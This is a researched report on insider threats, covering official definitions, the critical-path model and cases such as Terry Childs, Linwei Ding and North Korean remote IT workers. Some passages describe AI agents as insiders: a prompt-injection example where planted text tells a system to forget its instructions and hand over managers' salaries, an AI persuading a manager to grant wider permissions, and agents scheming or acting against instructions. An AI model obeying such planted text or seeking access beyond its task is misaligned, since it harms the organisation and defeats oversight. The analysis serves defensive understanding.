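# Insider threats and the "virtual trusted insider": how people and software abuse trusted access

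## Who counts as an insider, and what "virtual trusted insider" means

An insider threat is the possibility that someone an organisation has trusted with access will use it to do harm, knowingly or not. The usual examples are human: a clerk who embezzles, an engineer who sells a design to a competitor, an official who spies for a foreign government, or an employee who emails a confidential file to the wrong address. Such people are hard to guard against because, unlike a burglar, they already have the keys and know how the security works, and some can give orders to other staff. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, add that the insiders who could do the most harm are those whom a capable outsider, such as a hostile state, has recruited and directs.

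In recent years organisations have given the same kind of access to people who never enter the building and to software that acts with little supervision. Whether the software counts as an insider depends on the definition, and the definitions in use also differ on other points.

### The official definitions, and Paul Martin's

The American government's definitions go back to Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed in October 2011. It told every federal agency that operates or uses classified computer networks to set up a programme for detecting and preventing insider threats, and it created the interagency National Insider Threat Task Force to write the rules. The national policy, issued in November 2012 and reprinted in the task force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*, defines an insider as "any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource",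 where resources include staff, buildings and equipment as well as information and networks. It defines the insider threat as the threat that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The task force's *Protect Your Organization from the Inside Out* (2016) adapts both definitions for companies and universities, replacing harm to the nation with harm to the insider's own organisation. The 2012 policy is still in use, and the task force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) is a manual for meeting its standards.

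The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises private firms as well as public bodies, at first borrowed this language, quoting the task force on a web page archived in January 2021, *Insider Threat Mitigation*. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider more broadly, as anyone "who has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources. By this definition, an engineer who left last year is still an insider because she remembers how the system works, even if the company closed her account the day she left. CISA's examples include people who merely know a firm's prices and costs.

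Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's protective-security agency, and Sarah Mercer, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, define a human insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ...". The organisation shows its trust by granting access to things it values, and the insider exploits that access or intends to.

The National Insider Threat Task Force uses "insider" as a neutral description, under which nearly all insiders are harmless, while Martin and Mercer use it as something closer to an accusation. A hospital with 3,000 staff has 3,000 insiders in the first sense and perhaps two or three in the second, so any figure for the number of insiders depends on which sense is meant. The task force has not always kept to the neutral sense. One of its fact sheets describes the threat as coming from someone who "misuses or betrays" authorized access,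 "wittingly or unwittingly", although it is hard to see how anyone betrays a trust without knowing it.

Intent is also a problem for Martin's definition, because "betrays" and "exploits" sound deliberate. He and Mercer treat intention as a matter of degree and include unwitting insiders, so a nurse who opens a malicious attachment would count, though this stretches the ordinary meaning of those words. The task force and CISA avoid this problem by explicitly including unwitting harm. *Categories of Insider Threats*, from the American intelligence-industry association INSA, focuses on rules rather than states of mind. It mainly counts acts "in contravention of law or policy", witting or not, so an honest mistake that broke no rule would mostly fall outside it.

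The official texts agree that an insider is a person. The 2012 policy lists soldiers, consultants, contractors, subcontractors and any other category "of person" who acts for an agency. Martin and Mercer disagree, writing that the same definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". The substitution is reasonable for trust, which they define as the truster's psychological state, meaning a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good behaviour. Whatever does or doesn't go on inside a program, a company can be in that state about it as easily as about a bookkeeper, though the word "betrays" is harder to apply to a program.

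An insider is a person or system that an organisation has trusted with access to things it values. This definition combines the task force's neutrality with Martin and Mercer's term "entity", so it covers both staff and software. Most insiders in this sense never harm anyone.

"Insider risk" often means the same as "insider threat". The U.S. Department of Commerce, for example, defines insider risk in almost exactly the words that the task force uses for insider threat. Martin and Mercer distinguish the two. They define security risk as the amount of harm likely to arise if nobody takes further action, and insider risk as the part of it that comes from trusting people or AI systems. This makes insider risk a quantity that a defender can try to reduce, whereas an insider threat is a possibility.

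### Malicious, negligent and compromised insiders

Practitioners commonly sort insiders into three groups. A malicious insider intends to do harm, or seeks profit and accepts the harm. A negligent insider causes harm through carelessness. A compromised insider is a legitimate person, account or program whose access an outsider is using or directing. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity-security products, drew this distinction in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), and said that many ransomware campaigns now begin with compromised credentials rather than an attack on the network's outer defences.

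CISA further divides careless insiders into negligent and accidental ones. Negligent insiders know the rules but ignore them, for instance by holding a secure door open for a stranger. Accidental insiders make mistakes, such as mistyping an address or clicking a bad link. Real incidents don't always fit either category. SecureWorld reports that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception from the Department of Homeland Security. SecureWorld treats this as everyday, non-malicious risk, but the exception makes it debatable whether the upload was even negligent.

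The three groups also overlap, because "malicious" and "negligent" describe the insider's intent, while "compromised" describes who is in control. The task force's 2016 guide describes an employee in Austria who took source code from American Superconductor, an energy-technology company, and passed it to the Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel. According to the guide, Sinovel promised him a job and $1.7 million, and he received $20,000. He was both malicious and working for an outsider. CISA has a separate label for such cases, "collusive", which only partly resolves the overlap.

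The groups can look identical to defenders. Rex Booth, the security chief at SailPoint, another identity-security vendor, told SecureWorld that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account. This difficulty comes from how computers grant access.

### How a computer system grants access

A computer system establishes which identity is connecting to it (authentication) and determines what that identity may do (authorization). For example, an accountant's password authenticates her, and a separate set of permissions authorizes her to read the ledger but not the medical files.

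Her password is a credential, as is any key, token or open login session that a system accepts as proof of identity. A correct password shows only that whoever typed it had the password, and most systems don't verify anything more. In *The Insider, Naivety, and Hostility*, Thompson and Ford complained in 2004 that company networks trusted users "based upon credentials, not action".

Many credentials don't belong to a person. A program that copies files to a backup server every night, for example, needs its own account, called a service account. Such accounts and credentials are called non-human identities. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions as well as produce text. It may have a non-human identity or run under the account of the employee who started it, which affects whose name appears in the logs.

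Two old rules limit what all these parties can do. Least privilege gives each party only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task takes. Thompson and Ford observed that this rule is simple to understand but awkward to apply. Their example was the virtual private network, an encrypted link that in effect moves an employee's home computer inside the company's firewall, though the employee often wants only email. Separation of duties divides a sensitive action so that nobody can complete it alone, as when one clerk enters a payment and another approves it.

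### Software as an insider, before AI agents

The idea that a program can be an insider is more than twenty years old. In an article in *ACM Queue*, a magazine for software engineers, Thompson and Ford argued that applications, viruses and even hardware could be insiders, just as people could.

Thompson and Ford's main example was Microsoft Word. Early versions let an author embed small programs, called macros, in a document, and Word ran some of them automatically when a reader opened the file. Code normally has all the rights of the user who runs it, so opening a document let its author delete the reader's files or send mail in the reader's name. Most readers did not know that macros existed. The Melissa virus used macros to mail itself to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book it reached, at a cost that Thompson and Ford put at several hundred million dollars. Word was working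 as designed, so there was no coding error to patch. They noted that six of the ten most common viruses of 2003 exploited software flaws, but the other four, including the most common, succeeded because a user did something trusting.

They define an insider by location, as any entity operating inside the network's fortified boundary. This seems too broad, because it includes a virus that nobody chose to trust. If trust is the test, then the insider was Word, which the organisation had installed and relied on, and the macro's author was an outsider who had found a way to steer it. The same distinction applies when an AI agent follows malicious instructions planted in a web page, since the page's author is directing an agent that has trusted access.

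### "Virtual trusted insider"

"Trusted insider" is a familiar phrase in this field. The 2012 standards, for example, require agencies to teach staff how adversaries recruit "trusted insiders". "Virtual trusted insider" has no settled definition, and none of the official texts quoted above defines it. As a working definition, a virtual trusted insider is an actor that is present only through a network (a remote worker, a hijacked account or a software agent) and has the access of a trusted member of the organisation.

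Like the neutral sense of "insider", the term implies no guilt. It fits an honest bookkeeper who works from home and has never visited the office. The word "holds" makes it wider than "insider" in one respect, since a thief using a stolen account holds trusted access although nobody granted it to him. The employer knows the remote bookkeeper, the thief and an AI agent only by their credentials and their activity on the network. Nobody can recognise them at the door, and they have no colleague at the next desk who might notice a problem.

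Some of the differences that Martin and Mercer see between people and AI are also smaller when the person works remotely. They point out that most AI systems cannot act directly on physical objects and have to work through something else, such as the controls of a power plant. A remote worker has the same limitation. Martin and Mercer also note that courts can punish humans, while there is no agreement on who is responsible for what an AI system does. A worker using a false identity in another country may be nearly as hard to hold to account.

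### Five variables, four cases

Martin and Mercer offer a set of variables for comparing such different actors. The variables come from an analysis of known human cases, but Martin and Mercer think they also make sense for AI.

Intentionality is the extent to which the insider acts deliberately. External influence is the extent to which an outsider manipulates, directs or coerces the insider. Covertness is how well the insider conceals the harmful actions. Because the best-hidden insiders may never be discovered, organisations tend to underestimate how many there are.

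Timing is when the propensity to do harm first develops. Most known human insiders developed it after they joined, and deliberate infiltration is less common. An AI system could likewise arrive with a hidden flaw or change after deployment because of new data, tampering, or what Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers gradually rewrite its standing instructions. Finally, access is how much harm the insider could do with legitimate permissions alone. Both people and software tend to gain permissions over time. Martin and Mercer imagine an AI system persuading a manager that it cannot finish its work without wider permissions. They expect AI systems to have broader access than people on average, because organizations deploy them to process large volumes of data.

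Martin and Mercer concede that the variables are not independent, because concealment implies some deception and deception implies some intent. The table applies the variables to four cases. The placements are inferred from the definitions and were not made by Martin and Mercer.

| Case | Intentionality | External influence | Covertness | Timing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen password | Deliberate for the thief; the account's owner is unaware | Complete: the outsider is at the controls | High while the thief keeps to the owner's habits | After the owner joined | Whatever the owner has |
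| Employee hired under a false name | Deliberate about the identity; further harm may or may not be planned | Varies: alone, or for a sponsor | High: the identity itself is false | Usually before joining | Whatever the job brings |
| AI agent following planted text | Lies with the author of the text | High, perhaps for a single task | Varies: the text may be hidden while the agent's actions are in the logs | Usually after deployment | The agent's own |
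| AI agent acting against instructions unprompted | Disputed | None | Varies | Before deployment or after | The agent's own, plus any it can acquire |

The official definitions don't fit the thief well. He has no authorized access, so he is not an insider by the task force's wording. The employee whose password he stole is an insider, and if she entered it on a fake login page, she has done harm unwittingly. The thief's actions appear in the records as hers. The employee with the false name is an insider by every definition, because the employer authorized the person who turned up for work, though it was mistaken about who that person was.

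In prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an AI agent will read, and the agent treats it as an instruction. Martin and Mercer's example is a line telling the system to forget its previous instructions and hand over the salaries of all senior managers. They suggest equating an AI system's intent with its design and prompts. This doesn't suit prompt injection, because a planted instruction is also a prompt, so the attacker's intention would count as the agent's as soon as the agent read it. It is clearer to attribute the intention to the attacker and classify the agent as compromised.

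When an agent acts unprompted, there is no attacker to hold the intention. Researchers call such cases misalignment, meaning a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developer or operator intended. Martin and Mercer allow that intent might be "an emergent behaviour", present in neither the design nor the instructions. Elsewhere in the same paper, they deny that misleading output from language models shows deceitful intent or scheming, arguing that the models lack consciousness in the human sense. Yet RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a shorter commentary by the same pair for a British defence institute, states that AI systems can cause harm intentionally and cites research in which some models were already capable of scheming. These positions are difficult to reconcile. A defender can leave the question open and still fill in the other four columns,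 which cover things they can observe or at least investigate.

### What CISA's 2026 guide covers

On September 9, 2026, CISA published the first revision of its 2020 *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*. According to Infosecurity Magazine, CISA says the new AI material covers AI used to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld concludes that the guide leaves out AI agents and machine identities as sources of insider risk, and quotes Booth's view that insiders now include both.

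SecureWorld probably makes the AI section sound narrower than it is. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the section covers phishing messages and deepfakes, and also warns of employees with privileged access who might poison the data used to train an AI system, alter a model's parameters or leak information through AI tools the employer has not approved. These risks go well beyond deception, but the article does not contradict SecureWorld on agents. In every case it describes, AI is a means of attack, a target or a channel for leaks, and the insider is still an employee.

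Some of the guide's advice would be hard to apply to anything other than people. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* says an effective programme works directly with at-risk individuals who may be moving toward harmful behaviour, to intervene before an incident. The federal rules of 2012 also focus on people. They require awareness training within 30 days of hiring and a signed acknowledgement from each cleared employee that the agency may monitor their network activity. An agency could meet both requirements without listing the AI agents on its networks.

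## How employees turn legitimate access into damage

An outsider who wants to steal a company's designs has to get into the network, work out which of perhaps millions of files matter, and copy them without setting off alarms. An engineer on the project already has a password and, from doing her job, knows which documents took years to write. She may also know which transfers the security team checks. Her colleagues trust her, so they will probably agree if she asks them to run a report or lend her a badge.

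Nearly every employee has some opportunity to do harm with legitimate access, but few do. Researchers trying to learn what sets those few apart have mostly worked backwards from people who were caught.

### The critical path

In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Shaw and Sellers describe how a troubled employee can become dangerous. Their model has four elements that build up over time and may end in a hostile act.

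An insider's path to causing damage starts with predispositions, or what a person brings to the job. Shaw and Sellers include medical and psychiatric conditions that affect judgement, poor social skills, earlier rule-breaking, contacts with criminals or adversaries, and certain kinds of foreign travel. John Walker, who later spied for the Soviet Union, burgled a petrol station in 1955, and a judge let him choose between jail and the military. In a 2010 study that Shaw and Sellers cite, 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol, as did the CIA officer Aldrich Ames.

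Personal, professional or financial stressors then act on these weaknesses. Even a welcome event can be a stressor if it forces someone to adjust. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, did most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, soon after his mother's sudden death. Shaw and Sellers report that 78 percent of the insiders in one study had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review, before they contacted a foreign government, and 92 percent had by the time they handed over secrets. Some of that rise may only reflect the extra time, since people are more likely to get a bad review the longer they work somewhere.

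Concerning behaviour comes next, and other people can see it. It includes lateness, arguments, security violations and unreported travel, along with any predisposition that shows at work. In a study of attacks on computer systems, about 80 percent of the offenders had come to their employer's attention for behaviour of this kind. The behaviour is sometimes a clue to the kind of harm that follows. Chelsea Manning, the army analyst who gave a vast number of American records to WikiLeaks in 2010, had earlier posted a YouTube video of the inside of a secure facility.

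The last element before the act is a poor response by the organisation, which can be too lenient or too harsh. After Manning had a violent episode, the army took away her weapon but left her access to classified systems in place. At one company, a chief information officer who was dismissed for spying on executives' messages hacked its systems several years later, and said afterwards that the security staff's rude and humiliating treatment had motivated him. Coworkers may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or don't want to ruin someone's career, and privacy rules can stop managers from learning what the police or a doctor already know.

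The hostile act usually takes preparation, such as research, rehearsal or recruiting helpers. In a study of insider attacks at financial firms, researchers found that someone else, most often a coworker, knew specific details of the plan in 31 percent of cases.

### What the model can and cannot predict

The percentages all give the share of offenders who drank, quarrelled or had a bad year. An employer needs to know what share of people with those troubles will offend. Shaw and Sellers say that only "a small minority" of people with the predispositions go on to commit harmful acts, and that supportive management or other mitigating factors can keep someone from doing harm even after all the elements are present. They also concede that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established".

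They are less careful when they write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts," because their list of predispositions is long enough to make the claim hard to disprove. It includes depression, family visits abroad and professional contact with an adversary's officials. An investigator who already knows a person is guilty will usually find something on the list that fits. Even so, only 30 percent of the subjects in one early study of insider attacks on critical infrastructure had significant prior violations, so a check for arrests and similar trouble would have passed most of them.

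There is also little evidence for the order of the steps. Shaw and Sellers attribute the order to an unpublished 2010 manuscript by Rhiannon Weaver of Carnegie Mellon University, and they list it among the hypotheses that researchers could still test. A divorce or a clumsy reprimand can happen at any point in a career. The model is probably most useful as a set of questions to ask about an employee who has already caused concern, which is the main use they propose. They also suggest giving each person a score, and say an intelligence service could use the same score to judge whether a foreign official is open to recruitment.

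### How sabotage, theft, fraud and espionage differ

Much of the case evidence in this field comes from CERT, a group within Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which the US Department of Defense funds. CERT and the Secret Service began with 150 cases from 1996 to 2002. CERT's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure*, part of a 2012 handbook, reports that the total had passed 700. The Software Engineering Institute's guide to insider threats (2018) puts it at 1,500, and the next edition, *Common Sense Guide* by Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), puts it at 3,000.

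The commonly quoted patterns for each type of insider crime come from small sets of cases that researchers read closely. Michelle Keeney and colleagues examined 49 incidents of sabotage in a 2005 study for the Secret Service and CERT. Andrew Moore and colleagues based a 2011 model of intellectual-property theft on 48 cases. In 2012, Adam Cummings and colleagues studied 80 frauds against American financial firms, 67 of them by insiders. In 2006, Stephen Band and colleagues compared just nine espionage cases with 30 sabotage cases.

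| Crime | Typical perpetrator | Timing | Method | Cases studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT sabotage | Administrator or other technical worker with a grievance | After a dispute or dismissal, often after leaving | Deleting or altering data, often by remote login | 49 |
| Theft of intellectual property | Engineer, scientist, programmer or salesperson | Often within about a month of resigning | Copying material from the person's own work | 48 |
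| Fraud | Clerk or manager who needs money | Years into the job, then continuing for years | Changing records or selling personal data through ordinary permissions | 67 by insiders |
| Espionage | Employee with a security clearance | Repeatedly, over a long period | Passing on material that the job gives access to | 9 |

Saboteurs are less likely than other insiders to have legitimate access when they attack. In Keeney's study, 59 percent of saboteurs no longer worked for the victim by the time of the attack, and fewer than half of all saboteurs still had authorized access. The rest used accounts that nobody had closed, colleagues' passwords, or backdoors they had built while employed. Shaw and Sellers say that dismissed employees committed more than 80 percent of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure. That is hard to reconcile with Keeney's 59 percent, which includes people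 who resigned as well as those who were fired.

The fraudsters were slower and used less technical skill. On average, they had worked for their firms for more than five years before they began, and the firms took about 32 months to notice. An employee who adds a false refund every week is doing almost what the job requires, so the fraud is hard to detect from a single transaction. Saboteurs, by contrast, often want the victim to notice the damage.

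In CERT's larger collection, Gardner and colleagues counted 141 incidents in which insiders took data out by email, 90 with removable media such as USB drives, 80 on paper, 61 over the web and 42 by word of mouth. Paper and speech together account for 122 incidents, nearly as many as email, and network monitoring software would detect little of either. The most common methods of sabotage were modifying critical data (135 incidents) and deleting it (91).

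Termination is the most common stressor in the same collection, with 375 incidents, followed by resignation, with 245. These counts support closing accounts promptly when people leave. They don't show how dangerous a departing employee is, because CERT has no matching count of people who lost their jobs and did no harm.

A case enters the collection only after a court has convicted the insider or found them liable. The facts have therefore been tested, but the collection omits thefts that companies settled privately and spies who were never detected. The nine espionage cases are too few for firm percentages, since one more case would shift any of them by several points. In 2012, CERT replaced the categories "theft for business advantage" and "theft or modification for financial gain" with theft of intellectual property and fraud, so counts from before and after that year are not directly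 comparable.

### Terry Childs and control of San Francisco's network

Terry Childs was the main engineer of FiberWAN, the fibre-optic network that connected San Francisco's city departments. By 2008, only he had the passwords needed to administer it. On July 9 of that year, managers told him that they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He refused, then gave them passwords that did not work. Police arrested him a few days later. On July 21, he gave the real passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, who visited him in jail.

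The network kept running for all 12 days, and city staff could still send email, but the city could not change or repair its own network. Childs had also disabled the usual way of recovering a lost password on some of the equipment, and engineers feared that restarting those devices would erase their settings. He could cause this harm without breaking anything because the city had let its control of the network depend on one man's cooperation.

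Childs said he was protecting the network from people who had no right to the passwords, some of whom were listening to the meeting by speakerphone. In 2010 a jury convicted him of one felony count of denying computer services, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The court later ordered him to pay the city nearly $1.5 million. On appeal, his lawyers argued that the law was aimed at outside hackers, not at employees using access they were entitled to. The California Court of Appeal rejected that argument in 2013, holding that an employee can break the law by using authorized access to shut out other lawful users.

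The later steps of the critical path fit him fairly well. The reassignment was a stressor, he had recently clashed with a new security manager, and his superiors then confronted him before they had any other way into the system. A calmer meeting might have ended differently, but the city would still have depended on him.

### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software for its supercomputing data centres. In May 2022 he began copying confidential documents. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he pasted their contents into the notes application on his company laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. This may have helped him avoid detection, since the new PDFs would not carry the file names or markings that a monitoring tool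 might use to recognise the originals.

Accounts of how much Ding took vary because prosecutors counted different things. They told the judge that he had transferred 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* refers to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Those pages described Google's custom AI chips, the networking cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

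Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Zhisuan, and telling potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He did not tell Google about either company, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. While he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google badge so he would appear to be at the office.

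In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer. Google became suspicious that month and took his laptop on January 4, 2024, as Tweak.dk's *Tidligere Google-ingeniør tiltalt for tyveri af AI-hemmeligheder* reported after his indictment. Ding's case only partly matches CERT's pattern of theft around resignation. The final download falls within the expected month, but the copying from Google's network had ended more than half a year earlier, so a company that examined only his last 30 days of work would have missed it.

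A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found no sign at trial that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets.

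Prosecutors had evidence from late 2023 that Ding hoped to work with Chinese state bodies, including an application to a government talent programme in Shanghai. But the theft they charged him with took place between May 2022 and April 2023, and the judge would not infer from the later evidence that he had the same intention during the theft. An insider's purpose can change after he takes the files, which makes it harder to determine whom he was working for at the time.

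The theft convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for such serious conduct. Ding's lawyers had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported.

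The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related companies, saying that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

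### Ana Montes, a spy from her first day

Ding worked at Google for about three years before he started copying. But Ana Montes had agreed to help Cuba before she worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the American military. She joined in 1985 and became one of its leading analysts on Cuba. Among much else, she told Cuba the identities of four American undercover officers. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, and she pleaded guilty the next year and received a 25-year sentence.

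Shaw and Sellers suggest that Cuban intelligence may have recruited Montes during her junior year of college in Madrid. Federal prosecutors placed the recruitment later, alleging in an indictment unsealed in 2013 that a fellow graduate student in Washington, Marta Rita Velázquez, introduced Montes to a Cuban intelligence officer in New York in December 1984 and then helped her get the job at the DIA. In both accounts, Montes was recruited before she joined the agency. She objected to American policy in Latin America and took little from Cuba beyond expenses, so a search for unexplained wealth would have found nothing.

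Her method was also hard to detect. She mostly read documents at work, memorised what mattered and typed it up at home in the evening. She passed the material to her handlers on encrypted disks and received instructions as strings of numbers over shortwave radio. This matches none of the leading exfiltration methods in CERT's count. Because she was a Cuba analyst, any record of her opening reports about Cuba would have looked routine.

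Some colleagues noticed Montes behaving oddly. Shaw and Sellers mention that she reportedly left an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis and alienated others in her field. These were concerning behaviours under the model, but plenty of loyal analysts are difficult to work with. The model also assumes that pressure during employment helps turn a vulnerable person hostile. Montes did not need pressure from the DIA to become hostile, and better management there would probably not have changed her mind.

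### Disclosure by mistake

In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director of CISA, uploaded contracting documents to ChatGPT. The tool was blocked for most Homeland Security staff, but he had an exception. Politico reported in January 2026 that the documents were marked "for official use only" but not classified, and that the uploads set off automated security warnings.

Gottumukkala and Ding both moved an employer's documents from its network to an outside company's servers, though this was only one step in Ding's theft. The cases differed in purpose and concealment. Nobody has suggested that Gottumukkala wanted to hurt the agency, and no public evidence shows that an outsider read the files. The risk was that once the text had reached a public service, the government could no longer decide by itself who kept it or for how long.

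The critical-path model is of little use here because it describes hostile acts, and someone in a hurry can paste a document into the wrong window without having a grievance or a drinking problem. The exception made for the agency head may have mattered more than anything about his character. It removed a safeguard for someone whose position gave him unusually wide access to sensitive material.

CERT's collection is also a poor guide to such cases. It has a category for unintentional incidents, but courts rarely convict anyone for being careless with a file, so most mistakes don't qualify for inclusion.

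### How often it happens and what it costs

No reliable figure exists for how common insider harm is. CERT's case total doubled between 2018 and 2021, but the increase mostly reflects its work collecting old and new cases. Finance and insurance account for 28 percent of the victims whose industry CERT recorded, and public administration for 20 percent. Those sectors may have more dishonest staff, or they may look harder for insider harm and prosecute it more often.

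Researchers try to fill the gap by surveying organisations. Gardner and colleagues cite the 2017 *U.S. State of Cybercrime Survey*, which their own institute conducted with the Secret Service and *CSO* magazine. Forcepoint, a company that sells security software, sponsored it. Respondents attributed 20 percent of electronic crimes to insiders, but that figure includes suspected as well as known cases. Thirty percent thought that insider attacks did more damage than attacks from outside.

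Gardner and colleagues quote a more alarming finding from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm that conducts surveys for corporate sponsors. It found that 60 percent of the organisations it surveyed had at least 20 insider incidents a year, and that each malicious incident cost just over $750,000 on average. The survey's sponsors were IBM and ObserveIT, a seller of employee-monitoring software. Ponemon included only organisations that had already had at least one serious insider incident, so the 60 percent figure cannot be applied to companies in general.

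Ponemon's definition of an incident is also broad. It counts careless employees and outsiders with stolen credentials along with malicious staff, and carelessness made up about 62 percent of the incidents. Its cost figures include spending on monitoring, investigation, containment and repair, and losses such as disrupted business. The 2025 edition, sponsored by the insider-risk company DTEX, put the average annual cost at $17.4 million per organisation. That average covers many incidents at organisations chosen because they had such incidents, so it should not be read as the cost of a few malicious employees.

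Vendor sampling of this sort probably makes insider incidents look more common and more expensive than they are for a typical organisation, even if the sponsors tampered with nothing, because it selects victims. Undetected cases have the opposite effect. In 1995, ten years after Montes joined the DIA, an honest respondent there would have told a survey that there were no spies on the Cuba desk. Google likewise could not have reported Ding's copying while it was happening in 2022.

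These errors may not cancel out, because they affect different kinds of incident. The surveys pick up many misdirected emails and lost files, which organisations notice quickly, but few patient thieves and spies, whose harm may be much greater. Even when a case is detected, the harm can be hard to value. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that the judge ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Yet the American government considered the same theft serious enough to sanction five companies.

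## Remote workers under false identities, bribed contractors and hijacked accounts

Terry Childs, Linwei Ding and Ana Montes all worked under their real names, for employers who had met them. A person who works only through a network can gain similar access without anyone at the organisation learning who he is. He can get hired under someone else's name, win the trust of a project whose members have never met, or take over an employee's account. He can also stay outside and bribe a contractor to misuse their access for him.

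### How North Korean workers get hired

North Korea's government runs teams of IT workers who take remote jobs at Western companies. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a public warning from October, refers to thousands of these workers and estimates that the government receives 85 to 90 percent of the revenue they earn. Sanctions would stop most American firms from hiring them openly, so each worker needs an identity that passes as American.

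Most of the names these workers give belong to real people. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme That Generated Income* describes one supplier, Oleksandr Didenko of Kyiv, who sold stolen American identities that helped workers get jobs at 40 US companies. He received a 60-month sentence. Workers also rent Americans' professional-networking accounts, which often hold years of genuine activity, so a recruiter who looks up the applicant finds a believable career.

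The worker may do the interview himself or pay someone else to appear on camera. According to the FBI, paid helpers have also attended meetings, taken urine tests and submitted fingerprints. Some teams hire freelancers in South Asia or West Africa to apply by hand for as many openings as possible.

After the hire, the company mails a laptop to an address in the United States. A helper there connects it to a home internet line and either installs remote-desktop software or attaches a KVM device, a small box that takes over the keyboard, video and mouse connections and relays them across the internet. The worker, who may be in China, types on his own machine, while the company's records show its laptop in use at an American home. Investigators call a house full of such machines a laptop farm. Fortune (2025) reported that each laptop in the Arizona home of one host, Christina Chapman, had a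 label with the name of the employer and the associated stolen identity.

The salary goes to an American bank account and then abroad. Some workers keep the job but pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work. Four different people could therefore be involved: the one named on the payroll, the one the employer interviewed, the one who received the laptop and the one writing the code.

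Many of these workers do the job they were hired for, but the FBI says they almost always take company data, because most of them have to record their screens to show their superiors what they did each day. The recordings are stored on the worker's own device, possibly several connections away from the company laptop, where the employer's software cannot detect them. Other workers steal on purpose. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) reports threats to leak company data unless the employer paid, and death threats against former managers and their families after companies fired the workers.

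### The 2026 prosecutions

In April 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* says their group used the identities of at least 80 Americans to place workers at more than 100 companies from about 2021 to October 2024. The scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage.

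Kejia Wang managed the American side, supervising at least five hosts who together kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. He and Zhenxing Wang also set up shell companies to make the workers look like employees of real American firms. One overseas member of the group spent more than two months in early 2024 accessing the files of a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and took technical data controlled under American arms-export rules. Losing such data probably harms a defence contractor more than the lost salary does.

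The Justice Department (2026) announced its next large case on October 13. An Ohio indictment charges 14 people, including two Americans, Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena Carrillo. Their scheme allegedly ran from 2019 to about July 2025, reached more than 70 employers and brought in about $3 million. In late September, the FBI had taken action at more than 40 Texas homes that it knew or suspected to be laptop farms, and it seized about 187 laptops and KVM devices over the whole operation. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* that the department did not respond when asked whether the indictment and the Texas raids were connected.

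The raids fit the FBI's claim that the workers now spread their laptops over more homes, with fewer in each, so that one search does less damage. The Texas figures average fewer than five devices per home. In October 2024, agents in the Wang investigation searched eight places and recovered more than 70 devices, or about nine per place. But two operations are weak evidence for a trend, and some of the Texas homes may have held none.

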